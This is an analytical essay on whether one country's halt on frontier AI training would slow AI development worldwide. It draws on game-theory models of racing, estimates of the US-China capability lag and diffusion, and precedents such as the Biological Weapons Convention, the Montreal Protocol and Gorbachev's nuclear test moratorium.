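Roussel and colleagues describe four "worlds", depending on how C compares with each state's thresholds. An outcome is stable if neither state would gain by changing only its own choice. In "Preemption", the only stable outcome is that both states race. In "Trust", there are two stable outcomes, as in the stag hunt: either both race or both pause. In "Safe Harmony", both pause without needing to trust each other. In "Subversion", the leader pauses and the laggard races.

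### When the two countries are level

Suppose the gap is zero, the winner takes everything (W = 1) and uncertainty is low (σ = 0.1). Each state then has a 50 per cent chance of winning if both race or both pause, but a state that races while its rival pauses has an 82 per cent chance. Under the formulas, both states race if a catastrophe is less than 1.59 times as bad as a safe win is good. If it is between 1.59 and 8.86 times as bad, they are in a trust game. Above 8.86, each state pauses whatever the other does.

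These thresholds depend heavily on the assumptions. Each row below changes one of them and leaves the others alone.

| Two level countries | Pause if the rival pauses, when C is above | Pause even if the rival races, when C is above |
|---|---|---|
| W = 1, σ = 0.1, 15% risk | 1.59 | 8.86 |
| More uncertainty (σ = 0.2) | 0.76 | 2.16 |
| Smaller winner's advantage (W = 0.7) | 0.81 | 5.91 |
| Lower risk from racing (5%) | 2.93 | 5.16 |
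| Higher risk from racing (30%) | 0.58 | 21.27 |

A higher risk makes a joint pause easier to sustain. But it also makes a state less willing to pause alone, because the model uses one number for both the danger of racing and the speed gained from it. A state that races at 30 per cent risk gains a much larger head start than one that races at 5 per cent. Real shortcuts may not work this way, since a developer could skip a vital safety test and save only a week.

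The 15 per cent is a judgement based on expert surveys. Roussel and colleagues cite a survey of over 2,700 researchers, of whom between 38 and 51 per cent saw at least a 10 per cent chance of an extremely bad outcome. They also cite an earlier survey estimate of 31 per cent for the risk of bad or extremely bad outcomes. Median estimates for human extinction are often around 5 per cent. None of these figures measures how much more dangerous AI becomes when countries race. The model depends on that difference, which comes from setting the risk at zero for a state that pauses.

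### When the leader stops and the laggard does not

Of the four cases, subversion is the closest to one country's people wanting a halt and getting it. In this example, W stays at 1, σ at 0.1 and the risk from racing at 15 per cent, but the gap rises to 0.3. The leader now has a 95 per cent chance of winning when it and the laggard make the same choice. Both of the leader's thresholds fall below zero, so it prefers to pause whatever the laggard does, even if a catastrophe would be no worse for it than losing. The laggard races against a pausing leader unless C is above 3.93. The chances of winning given below include victories that end in catastrophe.

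| What the two countries do | Leader wins | Laggard wins | Risk of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both pause | 95% | 5% | 0% |
| Only the leader pauses | 82% | 18% | 2.7% |
| Only the laggard pauses | 99% | 1% | 14.8% |
| Both race | 95% | 5% | 15% |

When the leader acts responsibly, the laggard is tempted to race, because racing more than triples its chance of winning. Even so, a pause by the leader alone cuts the risk of catastrophe from 15 per cent to 2.7 per cent, while a pause by the laggard alone barely changes it. If each government did what its people wanted, the leader's people would therefore have a large influence over the world's safety, and the laggard's people would have very little while the leader raced.

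However, the model has only one round, so the gap never changes. In practice, a leader that paused would expect its lead to shrink. If C is 2, pausing remains the leader's best answer to a racing laggard until the gap falls to about 0.17, after which the leader does better to race. At a gap of 0.1, the leader would still pause if the laggard did, but the laggard will race in any case, so the leader races too, even if its government wants a halt for good reasons.

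A more serious problem is what the model counts as a pause. Roussel and colleagues define a moratorium as Armstrong's safety level of 1, at which a team still tries to build the AI, so somebody wins even when both countries pause. Their pause is more like a slow, very careful programme than closing the data centres.

The result changes if the leader halts for good and the laggard goes on to build superintelligence at a 15 per cent risk of catastrophe. The leader then faces the same risk as if both had raced, and it has given up a 95 per cent chance of winning. Because halting alone does not reduce the risk, racing is the better response to a racing rival however terrible a catastrophe would be. Two countries could still halt together if they feared catastrophe enough and trusted each other, but neither would halt alone, and both Subversion and Safe Harmony disappear. *Strategic Preemption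 Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) reaches a similar result with a different model, in which competitors race regardless of the size of the catastrophe.

A halt by one country makes sense again if it reduces the danger even when others continue. The rival might go more slowly without the leader's discoveries to copy, or more carefully with nobody to chase. These models include an assumption about whether the rival would do either, but that is a factual question.

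### Voters and officials can be in different games

Roussel and colleagues list among their model's limitations that it treats each state as a single rational mind. They note that a ruling party also competes with domestic opponents, and that the American one has to win a presidential election every four years. This simplification matters a great deal when judging what a country wants, because its voters and officials may weigh the risks differently. Suppose two countries are level, as in the first example, and voters in both think a catastrophe would be three times as bad as winning would be good, while officials in both think it would be only equally bad. The voters then face a trust game and would accept a joint pause, but their officials face a prisoner's dilemma and would reject the same offer even if they believed the other country would pause.

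Officials may also put more weight on losing to a rival. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) quotes a warning by Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, who recall the Cold War slogan "Better dead than Red". The three fear that officials could accept a double-digit risk of losing control of AI rather than fall behind.

In the model, a government acts on its own estimate of the danger, which can fall even while public alarm grows. Roussel and colleagues argue that governments' estimates have been rising, and cite President Biden's executive order of October 2023, that year's Bletchley summit and the safety institutes that several countries then founded. But most of this evidence predates the second Trump administration. Rendall and colleagues report that in early 2025 the American government moved to dismiss most of its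 employees who worked on AI, including on AI safety.

Limiting the model to two players probably makes a moratorium look easier than it is. Roussel and colleagues expect that adding states would shrink the range of cases in which pausing is rational, as extra teams usually increase the danger in Armstrong's model.

### Is there a race?

All these models assume that the rival wants to win. Rendall and colleagues doubt that China is trying to beat the United States to superintelligence. They see neither the secrecy nor the technology controls that marked the nuclear arms race, and they note that the US government has repeatedly loosened its limits on selling advanced chips to China, which would be odd if the two countries were racing. They quote Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh's *The Most Dangerous Fiction*, which concludes that the story of a Chinese race for superintelligence is "almost entirely constructed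 and promoted by US-associated actors". Much of the lobbying comes from technology companies, which know more about AI than the officials they advise and benefit when those officials fear China more than AI.

Some evidence points the other way. In October 2025, the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank, answered a call to prohibit superintelligence by pointing to Alibaba. Roussel and colleagues recount that the Chinese company's chief executive had announced a plan to reach superintelligence, with more than 53 billion dollars of investment. Alibaba's plan isn't Chinese government policy, but American companies' plans aren't US government policy either, and a government could adopt the goal later without announcing it.

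A race, as the term is used here, exists when each side continues partly because it expects the other to continue. The expectation doesn't have to be correct at first. If American officials wrongly believe that China is racing, they will speed up, and Chinese officials may then speed up in response. In the trust game above, a rumour that lowers the expected chance of a rival's halt from 80 to 50 per cent is enough to make a country continue when it would otherwise have stopped. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025) similarly argue in *Against racing to AGI* that racing makes opponents more likely to race. Models in which both sides choose at the same moment leave out this effect.

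If Ó hÉigeartaigh is right about China, a country that wants to halt has a better reason to test whether its rival would stop too. His argument gives less support to halting without finding out, because a Chinese government with no plan to race might decide to race if it saw the leading country halt.

### Would winning bring security?

The best-known case for continuing comes from Leopold Aschenbrenner's *Situational Awareness* (2024). *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (Amadori, Behrens and colleagues, 2025) sets out the reasoning he shares with several others. Once AI systems can do most AI research, the country with the best systems will improve them fastest, so a lead of a few months could keep growing until nobody can close it. Superintelligence could then produce cyberattacks, drone swarms and missile defences good enough to defeat even a nuclear power. Whoever built it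 first could stop every other AI programme and impose a lasting order on the world.

If this is right, the people of a country that halts might fall permanently under the power of a foreign dictatorship, and their wishes about AI or anything else would no longer count. Aschenbrenner adds that a country with a comfortable lead can use part of it to work on safety, while a country in a close race cannot. He expects that once China saw it was going to lose, it would accept a deal on safety in exchange for a share of the benefits and a promise that nobody would interfere in its affairs. On this view, a halt by the more careful country is dangerous because it leaves AI development to less careful ones.

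Rendall and colleagues reply that this plan needs a lot to go right. The United States would have to win, and to do so without provoking China into a preventive war. It would then have to frighten Beijing into accepting its terms or disarm it at a bearable cost. It would also have to choose to spend its lead on safety, and they see little sign that the Trump administration cares about this. An American monopoly on superintelligence could help a dictator at home as well as defend against one abroad. Nor is it certain that superintelligence could defeat nuclear weapons. They cite the political scientist James Fearon, who thinks that countermeasures could preserve a country's ability to retaliate. (These critics overlap. Dung is a co-author of three of the works discussed here and Hellrigel-Holderbaum of two, so their agreement isn't independent confirmation.)

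Ó hÉigeartaigh, whom Amadori and colleagues also quote, examines the assumptions behind a permanent lead. AI must be able to speed up AI research, and beyond some point the leader must be able to keep its advantage indefinitely and turn it into lasting power over others. He accepts that this could plausibly happen, so his argument is strongest against treating a permanent lead as certain and accepting large risks now to get it. It does not settle how far a government should go to guard against even a modest chance that Aschenbrenner is right.

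Abiri (2025), in *Mutually Assured Deregulation*, grants for the sake of argument that countries are competing for security and asks whether abandoning safety rules would help them win. He thinks the usual case for deregulation depends on three false promises. The first is a durable lead, but the performance gap between American and Chinese systems shrank from nine per cent to two per cent in thirteen months. The second is faster innovation, but clear rules can reduce uncertainty for companies and attract investment. The third is greater safety, but deregulation removes protections against cyberattacks, biological weapons and eventually AI that nobody can control. Because capabilities spread so quickly, a country that races without safeguards soon gives its rivals the same dangerous tools.

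The second of these replies doesn't apply to a halt, because good rules may cost a company little or even help it, while a ban on training stops the work altogether. The point about short leads does apply. In Roussel's model, reducing the winner's advantage lowers the threshold for a joint pause between evenly matched countries from 1.59 to 0.81. But a benchmark gap that closed in thirteen months doesn't rule out the change Aschenbrenner predicts, since his argument concerns what happens after AI takes over most AI research.

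Fast copying also weakens the case for halting alone. If rivals can soon match whatever the leader builds, they may be able to continue without the leader and reach dangerous systems almost as soon as if it had kept going. The leader would, however, lose little lasting security by stopping, because it would have lost its advantage anyway. If rivals instead depend heavily on the leader's discoveries, a halt would delay them more, but the leader would also give up a more valuable lead.

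## How much would one country's halt slow AI in the rest of the world?

If the country with the best AI stopped training new systems, companies elsewhere could still build what its companies would have built, only later. The halt would therefore cause a delay, best measured in months. The length of the delay depends on the lag (how far a follower's best systems are behind the leader's, in time) and on how fast the followers advance once nobody is ahead of them.

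### From a lag to a delay

Count progress in months of the leader's usual pace, and call the leader's level on the day it halts zero. A follower with a lag of L months starts at −L. If it then advances at a fraction r of the leader's former pace, it reaches rT − L after T months. The leader's last models still exist, so the world's frontier stays at zero until the follower passes them. Without the halt, the frontier would have reached T. The delay is the difference:

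Delay = T − max(0, rT − L)

Suppose the follower is 4 months behind when the leader halts, and measure progress in months at the leader's old pace. Two years later, the leader would have been 24 months past the point where it stopped. A follower that matches the old pace (r = 1) is 20 months past that point, so the world is 4 months behind where it would have been. At half the pace (r = 0.5), the follower is only 8 months past it, and the delay is 16 months.

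| Followers' pace (r) | Months until they catch up, if L = 4 | Delay after 24 months, if L = 4 | Delay after 24 months, if L = 8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | 4 | 8 |
| 0.75 | 5.3 | 10 | 14 |
| 0.5 | 8 | 16 | 20 |
| 0.25 | 16 | 22 | 24 |

While the followers are catching up, the frontier stands still and the delay grows by a month every month. Once they have caught up, the delay equals L + (1 − r)T. An extra month of lag adds at most one month of delay, but the effect of lowering r grows with the length of the halt. Lowering r by 0.1 adds 2.4 months after two years and 6 months after five. Two people who agree on the lag can therefore still disagree about whether a halt is worthwhile if one thinks r is close to 1 and the other thinks it is close to zero.

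The value of r can exceed 1, because foreign governments might respond to the halt by spending more, or the leader's researchers and chips might move to its rivals. With r at 1.2 and a lag of 4 months, the delay disappears after 20 months, and from then on AI is further along than if nobody had halted.

The formula covers a halt to training. A leader that also withdrew its existing models would set the world back by L months on the first day, because the followers' models would then be the best available. Withdrawal is feasible when users reach the models only through the company's servers. In the Australian Institute of International Affairs' *The Framework Transfers, the Leverage Doesn't*, Muhammad Amir recounts that the US Commerce Department forced Anthropic to suspend its most capable models in June 2026, and that the company could comply only by switching them off for all users worldwide.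 But Anthropic noted that rival systems already reproduced the vulnerability that had prompted the order.

### How far behind are the followers?

Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI progress, combines many benchmarks into a single score. On that score, the best open-weight models (those whose weights anyone can download) trailed the best closed models by an average of four months between January and late May 2026. Epoch measured the lag for each day by finding the last date on which the leading closed model was not clearly better than that day's best open model. The test was generous, counting an open model as caught up if it came out ahead in at least 5 per cent of resampled versions of the data. If the open model's central estimate has to be higher, the lag is six months. The average gap in score was 8 points, about the same as between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5, which OpenAI released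 more than eight months apart.

These lags all compare open models with closed ones, but estimating the effect of an American halt requires comparing Chinese companies with American ones. The open-model lag would start to grow if Chinese companies stopped publishing their weights, even though their engineers would know as much as before. If OpenAI published the weights of its best model, that lag would fall to zero, but Chinese companies still might not be able to train a model as good. The two lags are similar now only because nearly all leading Chinese models are open and the leading American ones are closed.

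Epoch AI found that Chinese models were 7 months behind American ones on average from 2023 to around the end of 2025. The gap ranged from 4 months to the 14 months it took a Chinese model to pass GPT-4. In April 2026, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI, 2026), the US government's AI testing body, tested DeepSeek V4 Pro and put it about 8 months behind the American frontier, although the benchmarks DeepSeek chose suggested about 2 months.

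The choice of tests explains much of that difference. DeepSeek's model scored 97 per cent on a mathematics contest, and GPT-5.5 scored 100. On an unpublished test of moving programs from one language to another, which no developer could have prepared for, DeepSeek's model scored 44 per cent and GPT-5.5 scored 78. The Decoder's *China is falling behind in the AI race* points out that CAISI probably has a political agenda, and that independent measures show a roughly constant gap while CAISI finds a widening one. But a non-government comparison, *How far behind are open models*, also found that public benchmarks understate the gap between open and closed models, by almost a factor of two. Applying that factor would lengthen Epoch's four-month gap to nearly eight months.

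A gap in percentage points is an even worse measure of how many months one model is behind another. The Next Web's *Stanford's AI Index finds China has nearly closed the performance gap* (2026) gives the difference between the best American and Chinese models as 2.7 per cent, down from between 17.5 and 31.6 points in May 2023. On a test where every good model scores above 90 per cent, the difference between good models has to be small, even if they are many months apart.

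Lags also differ by skill. In July 2026, *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from Britain's AI Security Institute, put open models 4 to 7 months behind in cyberattack skills, down from 6 to 10 months through most of 2025. On 70 short tasks, GLM-5.2, an open model from June, matched closed models from February. In a simulated 32-step attack on a company's network, it got about as far as a closed model from November 2025. The institute warns against applying these figures to other skills. Later in 2026, Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* put the newer GLM-5.3 6 to 7 months behind on cyber.

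All these figures measure how long ago the leader had what the follower has now. A government considering a halt needs to know how long the follower will take to reach what the leader has now. scaling01 defines the gap in roughly this way in *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* The two measures differ most when the leader has just made a jump. AISI describes Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, both closed models from April 2026, as among the largest advances in cyber capability it has seen, and says its lag figures cannot predict whether open models will match them.

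In July, Moonshot AI, a Beijing company with about 300 employees, released Kimi K3. Interconnects' *Kimi K3 the open weights escalation* estimated that the gap had shrunk from a disputed 6 to 9 months to perhaps 3 to 5. In the British and American institutes' joint *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), Kimi K3 reached step 17 of the same network attack on average, while the best American models reached step 28.5. It did not achieve the most serious kind of software exploit in any of 41 tasks, while the best models did so in 20 on average. But it completed the whole network attack in one of ten attempts, which only four publicly released closed models had done before.

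If the United States halted AI, a reasonable working range for the lag is 4 to 8 months. If only one American company halted, the lag would be much shorter, because the best models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic are only about three points apart in Epoch's May data.

### How capabilities cross borders

Diffusion is the spread of AI capabilities to other actors through published research, released models, copying, cheaper computing and people who move. Some of these channels would keep working after the leader halted, while others carry only what the leader has already made. This difference strongly affects r.

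Released weights are the most complete form of diffusion, because the recipient gets a working system without having to understand how it was built. AISI stresses that a release is permanent. The developer cannot recall the weights, and anyone can remove the safeguards and pass on copies. Released models can also be cheap to run. A long simulated attack that cost about $85 with Anthropic's models cost an estimated $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4 Pro. But a downloaded model does not improve by itself, so a recipient who wants a better one has to train it. American companies do not release the weights of their best models, so little of the most advanced American AI spreads this way.

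A company can train its own model on a stronger model's answers to a very large number of questions, without access to the stronger model's weights. This is often loosely called distillation. Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026) reports that Anthropic has accused Moonshot and other Chinese companies of doing this on an industrial scale, with millions of exchanges. Anson Ho's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (Epoch AI, 2026) reports that a model with 32 billion parameters trained on DeepSeek-R1's answers scored 94.3 per cent on a mathematics benchmark, against R1's 97.3. A version with 1.5 billion parameters still scored 83.9 per cent, but on a harder mathematics contest it scored 28.9 per cent against R1's 79.8. Ho thinks that distillation can reduce the computing a company needs several-fold across a broad range of skills, with two limits. Strong reasoning usually also requires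 the model to learn by trial and error, and leaders can keep their best models for selected customers. If a leader halts, followers can use its existing models to get close to its last level, but distilling those models will not take them beyond it.

Methods spread through papers, gossip and the knowledge that something is possible. Ho cites a small academic team that came close to reproducing AlphaFold 2, Google DeepMind's protein-structure system, within seven months, and several companies that built reasoning models within months of OpenAI's first. Copying still takes time, because even a company that knew a rival's method on the day of release would need perhaps three months to finish a training run. Methods also spread in both directions, since DeepSeek has published new techniques and American companies read the literature.

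Followers would benefit from falling computing needs even if nobody shared any information with them. *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models* (Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2024) estimated that the computing needed to reach a given level of performance halves about every 8 months, with a plausible range of 5 to 14 months. At that rate, a follower with a tenth of the computing that the leader used for its last model could train an equal one after about 27 months (17 to 47 across the range), even if its supply never grew. Chinese companies are much closer behind than that, so they must be gaining from other channels or from computing of their own. Computing needs would probably fall more slowly after an American halt, because progress depends on experiments, and companies with the most computing run more of them. Even so, a halt would become harder to police each year as training needed less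 computing and small models improved. Epoch has found that models small enough for a consumer's graphics card match the performance of frontier models from a year or less earlier.

People and companies can also leave. Most Chinese researchers who go to American institutions stay there, partly for the money, according to Ho. Junior researchers earn around $350,000 a year at OpenAI and Anthropic, compared with $100,000 to $200,000 at DeepSeek. A halt would remove the frontier jobs that attract them, and The Next Web reports that the movement of AI talent to the United States has already fallen by 89 per cent. If the law covers only data centres on the country's soil, a company could keep its engineers in California and have them run training jobs in another country. Some companies already span borders. Google DeepMind has its headquarters in London, and one of Epoch's datasets lists its models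 as both American and British, while a later one lists them as American. Chips matter at least as much as people. If a halt left American companies free to sell or rent their idle processors abroad, the countries that are behind could get more chips, which are what they lack most.

### Could the United States slow the world by itself?

American officials and companies often complain that Chinese companies advance by copying American models. They also warn that China would overtake the United States if Americans slowed down. *America First*, an essay that appeared after Kimi K3's release, argues that these claims are in tension. If Chinese progress depends on American progress, slowing American companies would slow Chinese ones too, even without a treaty. In terms of the formula, the essay argues that r may be low. It calls this speculation with little empirical grounding and proposes measuring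 what share of each foreign model comes from the public capabilities of American ones.

The essay also suggests that American companies could keep their lead by releasing new capabilities more slowly while continuing to improve their systems internally. That would deprive foreign companies of new models to copy, but it would not halt training. Someone who wants a halt because untested systems might escape control would gain little from it, since the best systems in the world would keep improving in private.

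The best evidence for a low r concerns computing power. In 2025 Anthropic spent over ten times as much on computing as the Chinese companies MiniMax and Zhipu AI combined. Ho argues that companies with more computing power are also more likely to make important discoveries, partly because testing an idea at scale takes a lot of it. OpenAI and Google, for example, developed modern language models, scaling laws and reasoning models. If Ho is right, a halt would remove the main source of the methods that followers copy, as well as the models they train on. He concludes that companies with a tenth of the leaders' computing power probably cannot make up the difference, but he concedes that his evidence is limited.

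Moonshot's Kimi K3 has led more people to believe that Chinese AI companies can do more than copy American models. The Flanders-China Chamber of Commerce's *Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 model reduces AI gap with U.S* quotes Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution as saying the model proves Chinese capabilities are "real, not just derived from distillation". Anastasios Angelopoulos, whose company Arena ranks AI models, told The Information much the same. The Decoder's *Just like Deepseek, China's Kimi K3 is forcing Western AI labs* reports that, a few days before the release, a research firm had said Chinese companies had too little computing power to reach the frontier. It puts Kimi K3 level with Anthropic's Opus 4.8 but behind the best American models. In *On Kimi K3*, the blogger thezvi accepts that Moonshot distilled from Anthropic's Claude but thinks this is far from the whole explanation. He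 adds that the model's score on a preliminary, unofficial measure falls exactly on the existing Chinese trend line.

Most of this argument is about how Moonshot built its current model, whereas r is about how fast Moonshot would improve with nobody ahead. A company could do all its own training and still rely on the leader to show which expensive ideas work. Another could distil heavily because it is cheap, yet manage nearly as well without it. The trend line doesn't settle the matter either. A follower that stays about seven months behind for years is advancing at the leader's pace, but this could happen whether China were independent and equally fast or wholly dependent on the leader.

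A better test would be to watch what happens when an American company makes an advance but doesn't release the model. If Chinese companies match the advance as quickly as usual, they can't be relying much on the outputs of American models, but if they take twice as long, they probably are. The test would be imperfect, because Chinese companies would still learn from the news that the advance was possible, and researchers would still change jobs and take what they know with them.

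r would probably change during the halt. For the first few months, followers could still query the leader's last models and reconstruct its methods, so they might roughly keep their present pace. After catching up, they would have to make progress without a leader to follow. Suppose China starts 7 months behind, catches up at full speed and then continues at half speed. Two years after an American halt, the world would be 15.5 months behind where it would have been. If China instead continued at 80 per cent of the old pace, the delay would be 10.4 months. Both speeds are guesses, but an American halt could plausibly delay AI by much more than the initial lag.

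Assuming a steady pace may understate the delay. Ho expects AI systems to speed up AI research itself within a few years, most of all in companies that can run many of them. Suppose that without a halt, American companies would have doubled their pace after a year. After two years, they would have made 36 months of progress at the old pace. A follower that started 4 months behind and kept to the old pace would have been only 20 months past the Americans' starting point, so the halt would have delayed the frontier by 16 months even with r at 1. But a follower that had caught up could use its own systems to speed up in the same way.

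An American halt might achieve less if Beijing responded by putting far more money into AI, and Ho sees signs of this in China's latest five-year plan. China will also probably make better chips in the long run, though Ho doubts that the gap will narrow much in the next two or three years. Washington could keep r down by continuing to restrict chip exports, but Axios reports that Chinese companies have obtained restricted Nvidia chips anyway. The United States would also lose its lead. In the example with half speed, China would be 8.5 months ahead of the frozen American models after two years, and its government would then decide whether the world's frontier kept moving. Whether the delay is worth losing the lead depends on the arguments about security and racing, which the formula leaves out.

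### What other countries could do

A Chinese halt would have nearly the reverse effect. American companies are ahead, so the world's frontier would advance almost as fast as before. It might slow a little because American companies use some Chinese techniques. If losing those techniques cut the American pace by 3 per cent, the delay after two years would be about three weeks. But Chinese companies make most of the best open models, so a halt would slow the spread of AI to people and governments that depend on them. Someone who fears hackers with downloaded models more than superintelligence in an American data centre would therefore benefit more from a Chinese halt than from an American one.

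Figures for computing show a similar concentration. Epoch estimates, according to PodRocket, that Google has about 25 per cent of the world's AI computing power, Meta and OpenAI about 11 per cent each, and Anthropic about 6 per cent. By these estimates, the four American companies together have roughly half, and each has far more than any Chinese AI company. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (Pilz, Sanders and colleagues, 2025), the best-known count by country, is older. It placed about 75 per cent of the computing power in its dataset in the United States and 15 per cent in China. The dataset covered only about 10 to 20 per cent of the world's AI supercomputing in March 2025, and much has been built since.

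The share of the world's computing that a country hosts can differ from the share it controls. American companies own data centres abroad, and Chinese companies can rent computing there. If a country with 2 per cent of the world's data centres closed them to training, their owners would lose money and some time, but customers could move the work elsewhere, and most frontier AI development would continue as before.

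Some countries with small shares make things that everyone else needs. The Dutch company ASML is the only maker of the lithography machines used for the most advanced chips. Taiwan's TSMC makes most of those chips, South Korea's SK Hynix and Samsung supply most of the fast memory used with them, and Japanese companies provide essential chemicals and equipment. If one of these suppliers refused to deliver, it would slow the leader as well as the followers, which a halt in a country without such a supplier cannot do.

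The delay from such a refusal would start late, because chips already in data centres keep working. Suppose, for illustration, that stocks and deliveries in transit last 12 months, after which progress everywhere falls to half its pace until substitutes restore the full pace at 36 months. The world would lose 12 months of progress. If substitutes arrived at 24 months, it would lose only 6. When the delay starts depends on the supplier. A stop in Taiwan would reduce the supply of new processors almost immediately. A Dutch refusal to sell new chipmaking machines would take much longer to matter, because chipmakers could keep using the machines they have, at least while they could get spare parts and repairs.

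In theory, this gives countries whose companies train little or no frontier AI a great deal of leverage, but the clearest recent use of it was on behalf of the United States. The Cairo Review's *A Costly Illusion of Control* describes how American export controls from October 2022 drew Japan and the Netherlands into the technology dispute with China against their will, and how both still resist some of the terms. A Dutch government that wanted a worldwide halt would have to go much further and refuse machines to chipmakers in Taiwan, South Korea and the United States. It relies on the United States for defence, and Washington could retaliate by withholding American parts that ASML's machines need. Taiwan would take a greater risk, since its security depends partly on American support and on other countries wanting to protect its chip industry.

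China can retaliate too. By May 2025 it had answered the American controls with bans on critical minerals and rare earths, and some electric-car companies stopped production. An essay in the Cairo Review puts the cost of disrupting the chip industry at hundreds of billions of dollars across companies including ASML, Samsung and SK Hynix. The essay is a sustained attack on export controls, so its estimate may be too high, but a supplier country would have to expect losses of this kind among its most important employers.

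Using the leverage also weakens it, because customers who have been cut off have a strong reason to find or build a substitute. Amir notes that China's chipmaker SMIC was producing 7-nanometre chips for a Huawei phone within a year of the tightened American controls, which were meant to prevent that. He takes this as evidence that the world can no longer stop AI, but it is stronger evidence that the controls failed to stop China than that they failed to slow it. According to PodRocket, the leading Chinese AI companies are still very short of resources and cannot immediately expand training as the big American companies have, and Tang Jie, who runs Zhipu AI, has said that the gap with the United States may be widening. A supplier could therefore still hope to delay its customers by months, but the delay would probably be shorter each time.

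Most countries have no frontier developer, no indispensable supplier and little computing power, so a halt in any one of them would barely delay training elsewhere, whatever the values of L and r.

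## Can one country's wish bring the others to stop?

A halt in one country delays AI elsewhere by some months if foreign governments carry on. But a government can also use its halt, or the offer of one, to change what other governments do, and most people who campaign for a pause want this. Astral Codex Ten's *Every Debate On Pausing AI*, a mock debate that takes the campaigners' side, quotes three of them. The activist group PauseAI is "primarily asking for an international pause, enforced by a treaty", which China would also have to sign. Eliezer Yudkowsky, the best-known advocate of a pause, wants enough major powers to say they are willing to stop that no country falls behind by stopping. David Krueger, who spoke at recent protests, would start with a conditional agreement between company leaders, then seek one between the United States and China, and then a worldwide one. None of the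 three proposes that one country stop while its rivals race ahead, which is the plan opponents usually attack.

Aguirre (2026), who heads the Future of Life Institute, calls in *Statement* for every country to immediately halt work on the most dangerous capabilities, especially AI that improves itself. He doesn't suggest that any country should wait for the others.

### Four ways to move another government

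The simplest way for one country to get others to halt AI is to set an example. A government that stops first may show that a country can stop without losing too much, or embarrass a rival government in front of its own voters. But if nobody follows, the first country bears all the losses from stopping, and a rival that wants to win can welcome the halt and keep developing AI.

A pledge that takes effect only when others join avoids this risk. Suppose A's parliament passes a ban on frontier training that takes effect the day B and C pass the same law. A's people would never have to stop alone, the prospect that holds back a country that would halt if it trusted its rivals. However, everyone may wait for everyone else, and the pledge has to specify who must join and what counts as joining. Hunt reports in *Why we need a moratorium on superintelligence research* that Demis Hassabis, the head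 of Google DeepMind, said in early 2026 that he would advocate a pause if other companies and countries followed suit. As Hunt reports it, the offer has no list of countries and no test of whether they have stopped, so nobody could hold Hassabis to it.

Trade measures make it costly to stay out of a pact to halt AI. Suppose continuing AI development is worth $10 billion a year to country B, and each country that joins the pact and stops trading with B costs it $3 billion a year. If three countries join, B still gains $1 billion by continuing, but if a fourth joins, B loses $2 billion. The early members therefore achieve little by themselves, but they make it possible for a later member to change B's decision.

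None of this prevents a government from promising to halt and then cheating. A treaty with verification deals with that by letting each side check on the other, but it takes a long time to negotiate and requires governments to let foreigners inspect places they would rather keep private.

### Biological weapons

In the late 1960s, the biologist Matthew Meselson and other scientists urged the American government to give up biological weapons. President Nixon's advisers concluded that a country with nuclear weapons gained little from biological ones, while poorer enemies might gain a lot. On 25 November 1969, Nixon renounced biological weapons without waiting for other countries to do the same, and ordered the army to destroy its stocks.

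Britain had already proposed a treaty banning biological weapons. The Soviet Union objected to banning them separately from chemical weapons, and dropped its objection only in March 1971. The Biological Weapons Convention opened for signature in April 1972, less than two and a half years after Nixon's announcement, and took effect in 1975. According to *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (Finke, 2026), it now has 189 parties, and none has used its right to leave on three months' notice.

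The Soviet Union signed the Biological Weapons Convention and then secretly enlarged its weapons programme, partly under the cover of a civilian agency called Biopreparat. In 1979, anthrax escaped from a military plant in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. The authorities blamed the deaths on tainted meat, and Boris Yeltsin admitted the violation only in 1992. The convention had no inspectors who might have found it earlier. Ken Alibek, a former deputy head of Biopreparat, later said that he and his colleagues had believed the Americans were cheating too. Nixon's decision to end the American programme helped persuade the Soviet government to sign, but it didn't convince the people running the Soviet laboratories that the Americans had really stopped.

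AI resembles biological weapons in that the same skills and equipment have harmless uses, so a secret programme can pass for a civilian one. But Nixon's advisers thought the biological weapons he gave up were nearly useless, and neither the US nor the Chinese government thinks that about AI. Training a frontier model is also harder to hide than running a fermenter, at least while it takes many thousands of specialised chips.

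### The ozone layer

In 1974, the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland warned that chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), gases then common in spray cans and refrigerators, could destroy the ozone layer. The United States, Canada, Sweden and Norway banned most CFC sprays within a few years. The European Community, home to several large producers, made only a modest cut. Other uses of CFCs kept growing, so the early bans slowed the damage but did not stop it.

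British scientists reported a hole in the ozone layer over Antarctica in 1985, and the next year DuPont, the largest CFC producer, backed international limits. It expected tighter American rules anyway, and it could sell substitutes more easily if foreign competitors also had to give up CFCs. Governments then agreed the Montreal Protocol in September 1987, about a decade after the first national bans.

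The protocol combined a conditional pledge with trade measures. It took effect only once at least eleven countries, accounting for two thirds of world consumption, had ratified it, so no country had to make the agreed cuts alone. Members then had to stop buying the controlled chemicals from non-members and, later, selling to them. In 1990 they set up a fund to help poorer countries pay for substitutes, and China and India had both joined by 1992. By 2009 every country in the United Nations had ratified the protocol.

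The phaseout of CFCs is the most encouraging precedent for a country that wants to halt AI. A few countries moved first, a few companies made most of the product, and the holdouts eventually joined. But CFC producers could switch to substitutes and stay in business. Aguirre thinks controllable AI tools could deliver the benefits people want, which would make them a kind of substitute, but they would not satisfy a government that wants a military lead. Unlike a secret training run, CFCs also leave a trace in the air that anyone can measure. In 2018, scientists found that emissions of one banned CFC had been rising for several years. They later traced much of the increase to eastern China, and emissions fell.

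### Nuclear tests

On 6 August 1985, the fortieth anniversary of the bombing of Hiroshima, Mikhail Gorbachev stopped Soviet nuclear tests and invited the United States to do the same. The Reagan administration refused, arguing that it needed tests to keep its weapons reliable and that it could not adequately check compliance with a ban. Gorbachev extended the halt several times while the Americans carried out more than twenty tests. In February 1987, after almost nineteen months, the Soviet Union started testing again.

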